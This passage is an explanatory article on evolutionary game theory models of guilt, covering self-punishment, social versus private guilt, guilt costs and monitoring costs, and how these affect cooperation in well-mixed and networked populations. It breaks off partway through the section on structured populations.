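# Can guilt-like self-punishment and repair persist among cooperating learning agents?

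## What does guilt mean in a model of cooperating agents?

Evolutionary game theory uses mathematics to study how rules of behaviour spread or die out in a population whose members interact. In its models, guilt is a rule that makes an agent give up some of its payoff after harming a partner and, in most versions, then stop doing harm. The loss may be self-punishment, which benefits nobody, or repair, which benefits the victim. The agent doesn't need to feel anything, because the models require only a counter and a deduction from its payoff.

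If two agents cheat the same partner and one then fines itself, that agent ends up poorer by the amount of the fine. If agents that earn more also leave more copies of themselves, selection should remove the self-fining rule. Yet people do feel guilty, often to their own disadvantage, and biologists and economists have argued since the 1970s that this disposition supports cooperation. Whether the rule can earn an agent more than it loses in fines depends first on the game.

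### The prisoner's dilemma

Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, neither knowing what the other will do. If both cooperate, each gets the reward R. If both defect, each gets the punishment P. If only one defects, the defector gets the temptation T and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues (2017), in *Social Manifestation of Guilt Leads to Stable Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, built the first analytical models with guilt as an explicit trait, and they used these payoffs:

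| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | R = 1 | S = −1 |
| Agent defects | T = 2 | P = 0 |

Each entry is the agent's own payoff. Defecting earns one point more than cooperating whatever the partner does, so two self-interested players each get 0, when they would each get 1 if both cooperated.

The donation game is a simpler special case. A cooperator loses c and its partner gains b, with b > c > 0, while a defector does nothing. The payoffs are therefore T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. The table above is the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. The dilemma is milder when the ratio b/c is larger.

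In the repeated game, the same pair plays for Ω rounds, usually ten in this work. Modellers also require 2R > T + S, because otherwise two players could do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating steadily.

Guilt can lower an agent's payoff. Suppose an agent plays ten rounds with an unconditional cooperator, earning 2 points for each defection and 1 for each cooperation, and the guilt cost γ is 1.1. An unconditional defector collects 20 points, and an agent that always cooperates collects 10. An agent that defects in the first round, loses γ and then cooperates collects 2 − 1.1 + 9 = 9.9. An unreformed payer, which defects and loses γ in every round, collects 9. The defector does best because this partner never responds to defection. Repetition helps a cooperative rule only when somebody's later moves depend on earlier ones, or when defectors have trouble finding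 unconditional cooperators.

### How a rule spreads

Agents in these models do not work out what is best for them. Each one carries a strategy, meaning a fixed rule such as "always defect" or "defect once, pay, then cooperate", which it has inherited or copied from another agent. The biological reading is that successful agents have more offspring. The cultural reading, which Pereira and his co-authors adopt, is that other agents imitate them. An agent A with payoff fA looks at another agent B with payoff fB and copies B's strategy with probability

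p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(fB − fA)))

This is the Fermi rule, where β is the intensity of selection. At β = 0, the agent has a 50% chance of copying the other, whatever each earns. As β grows, the agent copies almost every better earner and almost no worse one. At β = 1, the usual setting, it has a 73% chance of copying an agent that earns one point more and a 27% chance of copying one that earns one point less, so a poor strategy can spread by luck.

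Imitation alone eventually leaves a finite population uniform, and then there is nothing new to imitate. Modellers therefore add mutation, a small probability that an agent switches to a random strategy. If mutations are rare enough, each mutant strategy takes over or vanishes before the next one appears, and the population never holds more than two strategies at once. The chance that a single A mutant takes over a population in which the other N − 1 agents all play B is A's fixation probability:

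ρ = 1 / (1 + Σ (i = 1 to N−1) Π (j = 1 to i) [T⁻(j) / T⁺(j)])

Here T⁺(j) and T⁻(j) are the probabilities that the number of A players goes up or down by one when there are j of them (they are unrelated to the temptation payoff T). Under the Fermi rule, each ratio T⁻(j)/T⁺(j) reduces to e^(−β × A's payoff advantage at that point), so ρ is high when A earns more than B at every stage, from a single A player to almost a full population of them. The benchmark is the value of ρ with no selection, which is 1/N, or 1% in a population of 100. With the payoffs in the table and 100 agents, Pereira and colleagues put the chance that a lone defector takes over a population of unconditional cooperators at about 63%, or 63 times the benchmark. A lone cooperator among defectors has practically no chance of taking over.

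A shortcut avoids computing ρ each time. Strategy A risk-dominates strategy B if an A mutant is likelier to take over a population of B than a B mutant is to take over a population of A. In a large population this holds when

π(A,A) + π(A,B) > π(B,A) + π(B,B)

where π(X,Y) is what X earns against Y. Put differently, A wins if it earns more than B in a population split evenly between the two. Defection risk-dominates cooperation in the single-round game because 0 + 2 is more than −1 + 1.

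To persist, a guilt rule must meet three conditions. It must spread when rare, which in the well-mixed models means that a single mutant takes over a population of N with probability greater than 1/N. It must resist invasion once it is common. And it must keep a share of the population in the long run, which modellers measure with the stationary distribution, the fraction of time the population spends under each strategy as mutants keep arriving. Risk dominance compares only two strategies, so it cannot determine the long-run share by itself. A strategy might beat defectors but lose to a form of cooperation that sacrifices less payoff, which in turn loses to defectors. In such a cycle, every strategy is eventually replaced, but each can still hold a sizeable share of the time.

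### Who meets whom

The formulas above assume a well-mixed population, in which every agent is equally likely to meet any other, so cooperators cannot avoid defectors.

In a structured population, agents meet and imitate only their neighbours. *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2025) compares two such structures with a well-mixed population. One is a 30 by 30 square lattice whose opposite edges join, so every agent has four neighbours. An agent's score is the sum of its payoffs against those neighbours. Cooperators on a lattice can form clusters in which they mostly meet one another, and this protection is called network reciprocity.

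The other structure is a scale-free network, in which a few agents, called hubs, have very many links and most have few. The standard method, from Barabási and Albert, starts with a small linked core and adds agents one at a time. Each new agent links to existing agents with a probability proportional to the links they already have, so agents with many links tend to gain more. Cimpeanu and his co-authors used networks of 1,000 agents with an average of four links each, to match the lattice.

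### Guilt as a counter, a threshold and a cost

A game specifies players, strategies and payoffs, but not emotions, so *Guilt, Games, and Evolution* (O'Connor, 2016) models the behaviour that guilt causes. Guilt-prone people do less harm, they make amends or punish themselves when they do cause harm, and others treat people who look remorseful more leniently. If one of these behaviours increases payoffs in a given environment, selection also favours guilt there because guilt causes the behaviour.

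Pereira's group instead wrote guilt into the agent's strategy. Every agent has a guilt level g, which starts at 0 and rises by 1 each time the agent does something it counts as wrong. Its guilt threshold G, which can be anywhere from zero to infinity, sets how much of its own wrongdoing it tolerates. Once g reaches G, the agent can incur the guilt cost γ to lower g by 1. The group took the idea of a guilt level with a threshold from a 2009 design for battlefield robots by the roboticist Ronald Arkin and a colleague. In that design, a robot that had built up too much guilt could no longer use lethal force.

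Most of the analysis uses only the two extremes, G = 0, where an agent punishes itself after its first defection, and G = ∞, where it never does. The payoff formulas imply that for values in between, the agent first punishes itself after defection G + 1, so an agent with G = 3 defects four times before guilt reduces its payoff. If G is as large as the number of rounds, the agent behaves exactly like one that feels no guilt.

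An agent's strategy depends on its threshold, whether it starts by cooperating or defecting, and whether it changes its behavior after punishing itself. An agent that defects, punishes itself and then cooperates has reformed. An unreformed agent keeps defecting and accepts γ as a repeated deduction from its payoff.

Which acts count as wrong also matters. Under private guilt, every defection counts as wrong, whatever the partner has done. Under social guilt, a defection counts only if the partner cooperates or also shows guilt. Only social guilt sustained cooperation in the 2017 well-mixed model. However, it requires an agent to observe its partner's guilt or signal its own, and the 2025 model adds a monitoring cost, γs, for that.

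### What kind of cost it is

In these models, γ is self-punishment because the agent loses it and the partner gains nothing. Pereira and colleagues allow an agent to relieve its guilt by apologising, but the apology is only a signal and leaves the partner's payoff unchanged. In earlier models from the same circle of researchers, an apology gave the partner a material benefit. This is repair, and it changes both agents' payoffs because the wronged partner recovers part of its loss.

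Human guilt seems to include both self-punishment and repair. *A Dynamic Model of Guilt* proposes that guilt first acts as a punishment that makes people hold back, then motivates them to act once they have a chance to make amends. Its study gave White participants false feedback suggesting that they had reacted with prejudice to Black faces, and recorded their brain activity. Across five experiments, *Guilty Feelings, Targeted Actions* (Cryder, Springer and Morewedge, 2012) found support for the view that guilt is aimed at correcting a specific offence rather than prompting good deeds in general. If a guilty agent gives up payoff that no other agent receives, the model includes the self-punishment but leaves out the repair that the victim would care about.

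Guilt can also prevent defection if an agent anticipates it and subtracts the guilt penalty γ from the payoff of defecting. Under private guilt, defecting against a cooperator is then worth 2 − γ and cooperating is worth 1, while against a defector the payoffs are −γ and −1. In both cases the agent cooperates whenever γ is above 1. It then never incurs the penalty, but it earns exactly what an unconditional cooperator earns, and defectors can exploit it just as easily. The 2017 model includes such a strategy, a guilt-prone agent that always cooperates, and its payoffs are identical to those of a cooperator without guilt. This is why the literature focuses on guilt-prone strategies that start by defecting.

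In people, the two kinds of guilt are linked. Emotion Researcher's *The Functions of Guilt* describes guilt as a feedback system in which feeling bad after an act teaches a person to expect the same feeling next time, which discourages them from repeating the act. Agents in the evolutionary models have fixed strategies and do not learn this way within a game.

Expected guilt is also fairly easy to avoid. AlphaGalileo's 2025 press release *Guilt makes us more prosocial* reports an experiment in which nearly 8,000 people in 20 countries divided money between themselves and strangers. When told how their choice would affect the other person, 60% took the prosocial option, compared with 41% when they could choose not to know. The prospect of others seeing the decision, which ought to cause shame, made little difference.

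A bad conscience may change what a person does without taking any money or food from them. In the models, however, γ is subtracted from the payoff, which determines who imitates whom, so γ is a material loss. This makes the modelled rule harder to sustain than a feeling alone would be, because agents who follow it have to make up the lost payoff. Gaudou, Lorini and Mayor instead put an aversion to guilt into the player's preferences and left self-punishment out.

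The two penalties also don't simply add up in people. Miettinen and Suetens (2008), in *Communication and guilt in a prisoner's dilemma*, measured how guilty players felt after a game in which they could talk beforehand. Players felt guilt only when they had defected and their partner had not, which gives some support to social guilt as a description of people. They felt guiltier if the two had agreed to cooperate, and less guilty if one-sided defection was fined. The effect of the fine suggests that a material penalty partly replaces the felt one. The models cannot show this because they have only one γ.

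### Where the idea came from

In *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism*, the biologist Robert Trivers (1971) explained how natural selection can favour helping others who help in return, and how it can act against cheats. He counted "aspects of guilt" among the adaptations that regulate this exchange, along with gratitude, sympathy, suspicion and moralistic aggression. The idea is that guilt makes cheating less attractive because the cheat suffers emotionally for the material gain. O'Connor gives the example of a hunter who shares her meat because she would feel guilty about keeping it all. If the group reciprocates, she gets back more than she gave, and if it punishes hoarders, she also avoids punishment. On this account, guilt benefits the hunter because others respond to her conduct, and she would lose the meat she shared without any return in a group that neither reciprocated nor punished.

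In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank added a second way guilt can benefit the person who feels it. He was writing about commitment, the problem of making a promise believable when breaking it would benefit the person who made it. Pereira, Han and colleagues, in *Guilt for Non-Humans*, summarise his argument that moral sentiments such as guilt and anger make commitments credible when their expression is honest, so a person known to be prone to guilt is easier to trust. That person benefits from being chosen as a partner, which can happen before any offence. This depends on guilt being hard to fake, which is open to dispute.

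This literature most often cites an experiment by Timothy Ketelaar and Wing Tung Au (2003) as evidence that guilt affects human players. As Kjell and Thompson (2013) describe it in *Exploring the impact of positive and negative emotions on cooperative behaviour*, participants first played 40 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, which showed who tended to cooperate. One group then wrote about an event in their lives that had made them feel guilty, the other wrote about an ordinary day, and everybody played 40 more rounds. Among participants who had been uncooperative at first, those who wrote about guilt cooperated more than those who wrote about an ordinary day, but only in the first 10 of the later rounds. There was no such difference among participants who had already been cooperative.

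*The Role of Self-Blaming Moral Emotions in Major Depression* (Pulcu, Zahn and Elliott, 2013) reports that the change was clearest when uncooperative players faced tit for tat, a strategy that opens with cooperation and then copies the partner's last move. Guilt was therefore pushing these players towards cooperation when it was already the more profitable choice. De Hooge and colleagues later found a similar effect for guilt, but not for shame, in a one-off game in which players could give away coins that doubled in value for the partner.

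Kjell and Thompson did not reproduce it. They had 95 students write about guilt, joy or a normal day, then play ten rounds against a tit-for-tat program that the students thought was a person. The emotion made no significant difference, but the students' prior disposition to cooperate did. One explanation they consider is that guilt prompted by writing an essay differs from guilt that arises in the game. Ketelaar and Au tested something closer to the second kind with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Players who felt guilty about an unfair offer made higher offers when they met the same partner again.

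## When can guilt survive if everyone meets everyone?

A guilt-prone agent in a well-mixed population cannot choose its partners, so its strategy has to work against both defectors and other guilt-prone agents. Pereira and colleagues tested five strategies in such a population under two definitions of guilt. Agents with private guilt lost to unconditional defectors at every guilt cost tested. Agents with social guilt could dominate the population about two thirds of the time, but only if the guilt cost γ was slightly above the cost of cooperating.

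### The five strategies

- The unconditional cooperator (C) always cooperates and never feels guilt.
- The unconditional defector (D) always defects and never feels guilt.
- The guilt-prone cooperator (CGC) would feel guilty if it defected, but it never does, so it plays exactly like C.
- The unreformed payer (DGD) defects in every round and pays γ whenever it feels guilty.
- The reforming agent (DGC) defects in the first round. If it then feels guilty, it pays γ once and cooperates for the rest of the game.

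Whether guilt is private or social determines when DGD and DGC agents feel guilty. Below, "private-guilt agent" and "social-guilt agent" mean a DGC agent under the corresponding definition of guilt.

The examples keep the earlier payoffs (T = 2, R = 1, P = 0, S = −1) and a game of ten rounds. All payoffs are averages per round. *Evolutionary Game Theory Modelling of Guilt*, a shorter companion paper by Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues, explains how to calculate them. For instance, an unconditional cooperator that meets a DGC agent gets S in the first round and R in the other nine, so it averages (−1 + 9)/10 = 0.80.

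### Why private guilt loses to defectors

Suppose a private-guilt agent meets an unconditional defector. Both defect in the first round. The private-guilt agent then pays γ and cooperates for nine rounds with a partner that goes on defecting. Its average payoff is

[P − γ + (Ω − 1)S] / Ω

and the defector's is

[P + (Ω − 1)T] / Ω.

At γ = 1.1 these come to −1.01 and 1.80. The comparison between the two strategies looks like this:

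| | Partner has private guilt | Partner is an unconditional defector |
|---|---|---|
| Private-guilt agent earns | 0.79 | −1.01 |
| Unconditional defector earns | 1.80 | 0 |

The defector earns more in both columns, so it does better whatever the mix of agents in the population. Even with no guilt cost (γ = 0), the private-guilt agent would earn 0.90 to the defector's 1.80 in the left column and −0.90 to the defector's 0 in the right. Self-punishment adds to the loss, but most of it comes from cooperating with a partner that never cooperates back. In the simulations, the population consisted of unconditional defectors practically all the time, whether γ was 0.5, 1.1 or 10.

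### What social guilt changes

Pereira and his co-authors argue that guilt about harming someone makes sense only if that person isn't trying to harm you too, and they give war as an example. Their social-guilt rule follows from this. When a social-guilt agent meets an unconditional defector, it sees neither cooperation nor self-punishment, so it feels no guilt, doesn't punish itself and keeps defecting. Both agents earn 0, whereas the defector would have earned 1.80 against a private-guilt agent.

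Two social-guilt agents both defect in the first round, both lose γ to self-punishment, and then cooperate for nine rounds. Each averages (9 − γ)/10 per round, which is 0.79 at γ = 1.1. The rule is slightly circular here, since each agent's guilt depends on seeing the other's, and the payoff matrix is built on the assumption that both lose γ.

The guilt cost therefore works like a joining fee. An agent that pays it gets nine rounds of cooperation from other payers, and an unconditional defector, which never pays, gets none. This gives the upper limit on γ. A social-guilt agent earns 0 against a defector, as another defector would, so it comes out ahead if it earns anything at all with its own kind:

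γ < (Ω − 1)(R − P), or γ < (Ω − 1)(b − c) in the donation game.

In words, the fee must be smaller than the total benefit of mutual cooperation in the remaining rounds. In the example, the limit is 9.

A single social-guilt agent among defectors has nobody to cooperate with, so at first it earns the same as they do. If a defector happens to imitate it, the two social-guilt agents earn more when they meet. At γ = 1.1, in a population of 100, the lone agent takes over with a probability of about 7%, 7.1 times the benchmark of 1/N.

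### Why the guilt cost must exceed the cost of cooperating

An unreformed payer is more dangerous to social-guilt agents than an open defector. It defects in every round but also visibly punishes itself, losing γ each time. A social-guilt partner takes the self-punishment as a sign of guilt and keeps cooperating, so the unreformed payer gets T − γ in each of the nine later rounds. It would get R in each if it reformed, so reforming gives a higher payoff only if γ > T − R.

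The same comparison applies when the partner is itself an unreformed payer. An agent that has reformed now gets S in each later round, and one that has not gets P − γ, so reforming is better if γ > P − S. In the donation game T − R and P − S both equal c. Against an unconditional defector the social-guilt agent and the unreformed payer earn the same, because neither feels guilty and both keep defecting. Against any other partner, the social-guilt agent's average advantage over the unreformed payer is

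(Ω − 1)(γ − c) / Ω.

For other prisoner's dilemmas, the risk-dominance condition takes the average of the two thresholds, γ > (T + P − R − S)/2. In the donation game, the limits together are

c < γ < (Ω − 1)(b − c).

If the guilt penalty γ is below c, an agent gains by defecting and accepting the penalty every time. If γ is above the upper limit, cooperating afterwards cannot make up for the first penalty. With the example's numbers, γ must lie between 1 and 9.

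The next table gives what one agent of each kind earns per round in a population that otherwise consists of social-guilt agents.

| | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1.1 | γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social-guilt agent | 0.85 | 0.79 | −0.10 |
| Unreformed payer | 1.30 | 0.70 | −8.20 |
| Unconditional defector | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

At γ = 0.5, an unreformed payer earns 1.30 against the others' 0.85 and has about a 36% chance of taking over. But once unreformed payers mostly meet one another, each loses 0.5 a round to self-punishment and gains nothing from it, so an unconditional defector has about a 39% chance of replacing them. Social-guilt agents then replace the defectors much more slowly, with a 7.3% chance per mutant. This slow step explains the long-run shares that Pereira and colleagues report at this guilt cost: 72% of the time for defectors, 15% for social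 guilt and 14% for unreformed payers.

At γ = 10, social-guilt agents lose more in the first round than they gain from nine rounds of cooperation, and the population consists of unconditional defectors practically all the time.

### How unconditional cooperators replace guilty agents

The last row of the table contains the weak point. At γ = 1.1 an unconditional cooperator earns 0.80 among social-guilt agents, which earn 0.79 themselves. It cooperates in the first round while they defect, and from the second round on it plays as they do. Cooperating in that first round costs it c compared with defecting. Defecting costs a social-guilt agent γ. The cooperator is therefore ahead by

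(γ − c) / Ω

per round, and this holds whether the partner is a social-guilt agent or another cooperator.

So any guilt cost γ high enough for social guilt to beat unreformed payers also gives the cooperator an advantage over social guilt. Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2023), in *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt*, an early version of the study that compares well-mixed populations with networks, point out that the condition for beating one rival is the reverse of the condition for beating the other. In the donation game, no value of γ lets a social-guilt agent beat both. A guilt cost that makes repeated defection unprofitable also makes the first defection unprofitable, and the cooperator avoids that cost by never defecting.

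Selection would have to act fairly strongly against the cooperator to keep it out, but here the cooperator has a slight advantage of 0.01 per round. At γ = 1.1, a lone cooperator takes over a social-guilt population with a probability of 1.6%, compared with 1% for a neutral mutant. The resulting population of cooperators has no defence against defectors, and a single defector will probably take it over. After that, social guilt returns only when a social-guilt mutant succeeds.

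In the long run, at this guilt cost, social guilt is the prevailing strategy 67% of the time, unconditional defection 30%, and each of the two kinds of cooperation about 2%. Cooperators are common only briefly, as the population moves toward defection. Social guilt passes two of the three tests of persistence, because it can spread from rarity among defectors and it keeps a large long-run share. It fails the third because it cannot resist invasion.

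The companion paper nevertheless describes guilt as leading to an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that a few agents using a different strategy cannot invade. This contradicts the paper's own payoffs. When γ > c, unconditional cooperators can invade, when γ < c, unreformed payers can, and when γ = c, all three strategies earn the same.

The claim could be true of a different prisoner's dilemma. The simulations in both papers used donation games, in which an agent gains as much by defecting on a cooperator as it saves by defecting on a defector. With payoffs of T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = −1 instead, the gain is 1 and the saving is 2. At γ = 1.5, social-guilt agents would then earn 2.65 a round among themselves. A cooperator among them would earn 2.60, an unreformed payer 2.20 and a defector 1.00, so none of them could invade while rare.

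Similar cycles appear in models without guilt. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with three strategies, *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection* found that the population moved from always defecting to tit for tat, then to always cooperating, and back to always defecting. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, explain the move from tit for tat to always cooperating. The two strategies earn the same when they meet each other, so unconditional cooperators can become common by chance. If tit for tat's complexity also slightly lowers its payoff, unconditional cooperators have an advantage. Social-guilt agents are at the same disadvantage whenever γ is above c, because their payoff is reduced by a defence that unconditional cooperators don't have.

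García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, use the term "indirect invasion" for when a harmless mutant allows invasion by a strategy that could not have invaded by itself. Costly punishment of others has the same problem. Cooperators who leave the punishing to others undermine the punishers, and defectors can then invade (*Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, 2008).

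### Why the useful range is so narrow

The pairwise conditions allow γ to be anywhere from 1 to 9, but Pereira and colleagues found that when b/c = 2, social guilt was the most frequent strategy only for γ between about 1.0 and 1.5. The ranges differ because the pairwise conditions compare social guilt with the two defecting strategies but not with the cooperators.

The cooperator's advantage grows with γ. At γ = 1.5, a lone cooperator takes over a social-guilt population with a probability of 4.9%, about three times the figure at γ = 1.1. A mutant of either cooperating strategy, C or CGC, can start the decline. A social-guilt mutant takes over a population of defectors with a probability of only about 7%. Once the two cooperators' probabilities add up to more than that, the population falls into defection faster than it recovers. By this calculation, defectors become more frequent than social-guilt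 agents at a γ of about 1.35, reasonably close to the paper's rough figure for the upper end.

Social-guilt agents can therefore beat defectors one-on-one while defectors still make up most of the population. The 2023 preprint also found this. Social guilt was most frequent when γ was near c. At higher values of γ, defectors became more common, even though they were still weaker than social-guilt agents one-on-one.

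For b/c = 4, Pereira and his co-authors report a much wider range, from about 1.0 to 5.0, but the published matrix does not lead to this result. The same formulas that reproduce the results at b/c = 2 put the upper end at about 1.7. A larger benefit does help social guilt replace defectors, raising the probability from about 7% to about 13% when b = 4 and c = 1. But it does not affect the cooperator's advantage, because (γ − c)/Ω does not contain b. The reported 5.0 therefore calls for caution, though the matrix does support the general finding that milder dilemmas favour social guilt.

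The best guilt cost γ also stays close to c in the paper's plots, never more than about 12% above it. For a given game length, it doesn't depend on b/c once that ratio is at least 1.5. The paper describes this as a numerical observation that still needs an analytical explanation. The best γ probably doesn't depend on b/c partly because b doesn't appear in the social-guilt agent's margins over either the unreformed payer or the cooperator. The best γ is just high enough to keep unreformed payers out, because any more only helps the cooperators.

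### Longer games

Longer games help social guilt survive because an agent incurs the guilt cost once and then cooperates for more rounds. With 100 rounds instead of ten, the upper limit in the example rises from 9 to 99, and the cooperator's advantage at γ = 1.1 falls from 0.01 to 0.001 per round. Pereira and colleagues compared games of 10, 100 and 1,000 rounds and found that in longer games social guilt was somewhat more frequent and the best guilt cost was slightly higher.

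Longer games make it less likely that cooperators will take over and defectors will then invade, but they cannot rule this out. Even if the cooperator's advantage disappeared, a lone cooperator would still have a 1% chance of taking over a population of 100, the same as under neutral drift, and defectors could then invade.

### Agents that tolerate some wrongdoing

Everything so far assumes a guilt threshold of G = 0. An agent with a higher threshold defects G + 1 times before it pays γ and reforms. The condition for social guilt to beat both defecting strategies becomes

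c < γ < (Ω − G − 1)(b − c).

Each extra tolerated offence removes one round of cooperation, which reduces the return on the fee. In the ten-round example, the upper limit on the guilt cost is 6 at G = 3, 2 at G = 7 and 1 at G = 8. At G = 8 the lower limit is also 1, so no guilt cost works.

A stricter conscience might therefore seem better. But Pereira and colleagues found that at γ = 1.1 social guilt was highly frequent over a wide range of intermediate thresholds, and the payoffs show that a little tolerance removes the weakness to cooperators. An unconditional cooperator gives up c in each of the G + 1 rounds in which a social-guilt agent defects, while the social-guilt agent pays γ only once for all of them. The cooperator's advantage is now

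[γ − (G + 1)c] / Ω,

which is negative as long as γ is below (G + 1)c. The unreformed payer gets no such discount, because after the tolerated offences it pays γ for every further one.

With G = 1 and γ = 1.1, social-guilt agents earn 0.69 a round when they play each other. Among them, an agent that punishes itself but keeps defecting earns 0.61, a cooperator 0.60 and a defector 0. None of the other four strategies can invade, and the population consists of social-guilt agents almost all the time.

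This stability comes with less cooperation between social-guilt agents, who cooperate with each other in nine rounds out of ten at G = 0, eight at G = 1 and six at G = 3. In the paper, overall cooperation was highest at the smallest threshold that brought social guilt close to its maximum frequency. In the example, the formulas give overall cooperation of about 64% at G = 0 and just under 80% at G = 1. The population cooperates more at G = 1, even though social-guilt agents each get away with one offence, because unconditional cooperators no longer replace them.

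This result relies on the large assumption that all guilt-prone agents in a population have the same threshold. A more tolerant agent would gain an extra unpunished defection against every unconditional cooperator it met, so thresholds might rise over time. Pereira and his co-authors left populations with several thresholds to future work, and their matrix does not specify what happens when a strict agent meets a more tolerant one.

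### What the model leaves out

The agents never defect by mistake, so a guilt-prone cooperator behaves identically to an unconditional one. They also observe their partners' guilt without error and without giving up any points, although the companion paper suggests that people would have to read it from signs such as frowning or avoiding eye contact. The victim gains nothing from the other agent's self-punishment, and the main paper presents the finding that guilt can spread anyway as a result in its own right. At γ = 1.1, two social-guilt agents together earn 18 points by cooperating in a ten-round game and lose 2.2 of them to self-punishment.

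The choice of five strategies also affects the numbers. C and CGC play identically but count as two strategies, so random mutation produces a cooperator twice as often as it otherwise would. Removing CGC alone, as in the 2023 preprint, raises the share of social guilt at γ = 1.1 from 67% to about 80%. In *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, García and Traulsen (2012) examined two other models, one of reciprocity and one of punishment, and found that reasonable alternatives to making every mutation equally likely led to less cooperation in both.

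Tit for tat, an obvious competitor, is also missing. Two tit-for-tat players earn 1.00 a round from the start, compared with 0.79 for two social-guilt agents at γ = 1.1, because they never defect on each other and so never punish themselves. Social guilt does have one advantage: it loses nothing to an unconditional defector, while a tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and so loses 0.10 a round on average in a ten-round game. The five-strategy model shows that social guilt can do well against agents whose behaviour is fixed in advance, but not that guilt adds anything where agents can already reciprocate.

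It's hard to predict how a fuller set of strategies would change the results. In their 2025 paper on picking strategies, García and Traulsen found that a set containing only tit for tat and the two unconditional strategies somewhat overstated cooperation. In *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation* (2025), Song, Ogbo and colleagues, including Han from the guilt papers, extended a model of costless promises from four strategies to all eight possible ones. On a lattice, the full set supported more cooperation than the smaller one. In a well-mixed population, defectors still prevailed, but a different kind became dominant.

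The fixed number of rounds gives agents another way to exploit social guilt. García and van Veelen point out that when players know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, since nobody can respond afterwards. None of the five strategies can count rounds, but an agent that followed the social-guilt rule for nine rounds and then defected in the tenth without punishing itself would earn 0.89 a round among social-guilt agents at γ = 1.1, while they would earn 0.79.

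## What changes when agents meet only their neighbours?

Social guilt had no monitoring cost in the 2017 model, but Cimpeanu and colleagues add one, γs, which private guilt avoids. Defectors exploit agents with private guilt when everyone meets everyone, but such an agent never meets a defector if all its neighbours share its strategy. The study therefore puts both kinds of guilt into one population, first well-mixed and then on networks.

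### Six strategies and a monitoring cost

The population contains unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors and four guilt-prone strategies. Agents with private or social guilt either reform after the first defection or keep defecting and punishing themselves. As before, "private-guilt agent" and "social-guilt agent" mean the agents that reform. The study leaves out the guilt-prone cooperator.

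The table gives the row agent's average payoff per round in a ten-round game with b = 2, c = 1, a guilt cost γ of 1.5 and a monitoring cost γs of 0.1. The columns list the partners in the same order as the rows.

| | C | D | Private, unreformed | Private guilt | Social, unreformed | Social guilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator (C) | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.80 | −1.00 | 0.80 |
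| Unconditional defector (D) | 2.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Private, unreformed (DGDN) | 0.50 | −1.50 | −1.50 | 0.30 | −1.50 | 0.30 |
| Private guilt (DGCN) | 0.95 | −1.05 | −1.05 | 0.75 | −1.05 | 0.75 |
| Social, unreformed (DGDS) | 0.40 | −0.10 | −1.60 | 0.20 | −1.60 | 0.20 |
| Social guilt (DGCS) | 0.94 | −0.10 | −1.06 | 0.74 | −1.06 | 0.74 |

Two entries in the bottom row matter most. Paired with its own kind, a social-guilt agent averages

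[P − γ − γs + (Ω − 1)R] / Ω

and against an unconditional defector it averages P − γs. In the first case it pays the monitoring cost once in the whole game. In the second it pays in every round, ten times as much in total. The article doesn't explain the difference, but one reading is that an agent has to go on watching a partner that has not yet shown any guilt.

These numbers come from the matrix in a short conference version, Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2023), *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt in Structured Populations*. The matrix in the 2025 journal article differs in two rows. It applies the monitoring cost to private guilt as well, and it gives social-guilt agents the reward for mutual cooperation when their partner is still defecting. Both differences look like misprints, because they would make private and social guilt earn the same against each other, whereas the article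 states that private guilt wins whenever γs is above zero.

### How much monitoring can social guilt afford?

In a well-mixed population, social guilt risk-dominates unconditional defection if

γ + (Ω + 1)γs < (Ω − 1)(b − c).

With γs = 0 this is the upper limit on the guilt cost from the earlier model. The monitoring cost counts Ω + 1 times because a social-guilt agent pays it in all Ω rounds against a defector and once more with its own kind. For ten rounds and c = 1, the condition works out as follows:

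| | b = 2 | b = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | γ + 11γs < 9 | γ + 11γs < 27 |
| Highest γ if γs = 0.1 | 7.9 | 25.9 |
| Highest γ if γs = 0.5 | 3.5 | 21.5 |
| Highest γs if γ = 1.1 | 0.72 | 2.35 |

Cimpeanu and colleagues give (Ω − 1)(b − c)/(Ω + 1) as a general ceiling on the monitoring cost. This ceiling is 0.82 at b = 2 and 2.45 at b = 4. It assumes a guilt cost of zero, but social guilt needs a positive guilt cost because it also has to beat the unreformed payers. The private unreformed payer is the harder of the two to beat because it does not bear the monitoring cost. Social guilt risk-dominates it only if γ > c + γs/(Ω − 1). Combining the two conditions lowers the ceiling to 0.72 at b = 2 and 2.34 at b = 4.

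Risk dominance compares two strategies at equal numbers, though, and a new mutant starts alone. Without a monitoring cost, a lone social-guilt agent among defectors earns as much as they do. With any monitoring cost, it earns −γs while they earn 0, so in an infinitely large population it would die out. At γ = 1.5, social-guilt agents would have to make up about 12% of the population before they out-earned defectors if γs were 0.1, and about 42% if γs were 0.5.

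In a population of 100, a few mutants can get over a low barrier by chance. With γ = 1.1 and b = 2, applying the fixation probability formula to the matrix gives a lone social-guilt agent a little over a 2% chance of taking over at γs = 0.1, compared with about 7% when monitoring is free. That is still above the 1% benchmark, which the chance falls to at a monitoring cost of about 0.16, or about 0.32 if b = 4. A small monitoring cost therefore makes spreading harder without preventing it, but social guilt loses the ability to spread from rarity at a much lower cost than the one at which it loses risk dominance. Between γs = 0.16 and γs = 0.72, it would beat defectors if it were already common, but it rarely becomes common.

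### From social guilt to private guilt to defection

The monitoring cost also creates a new way for social guilt to decay. When every agent in a population has social guilt, there are no defectors to watch for. A private-guilt mutant behaves exactly as the others do towards these partners but avoids the monitoring cost, γs. This gives it an advantage of γs/Ω per round, whatever the proportions of the two types.

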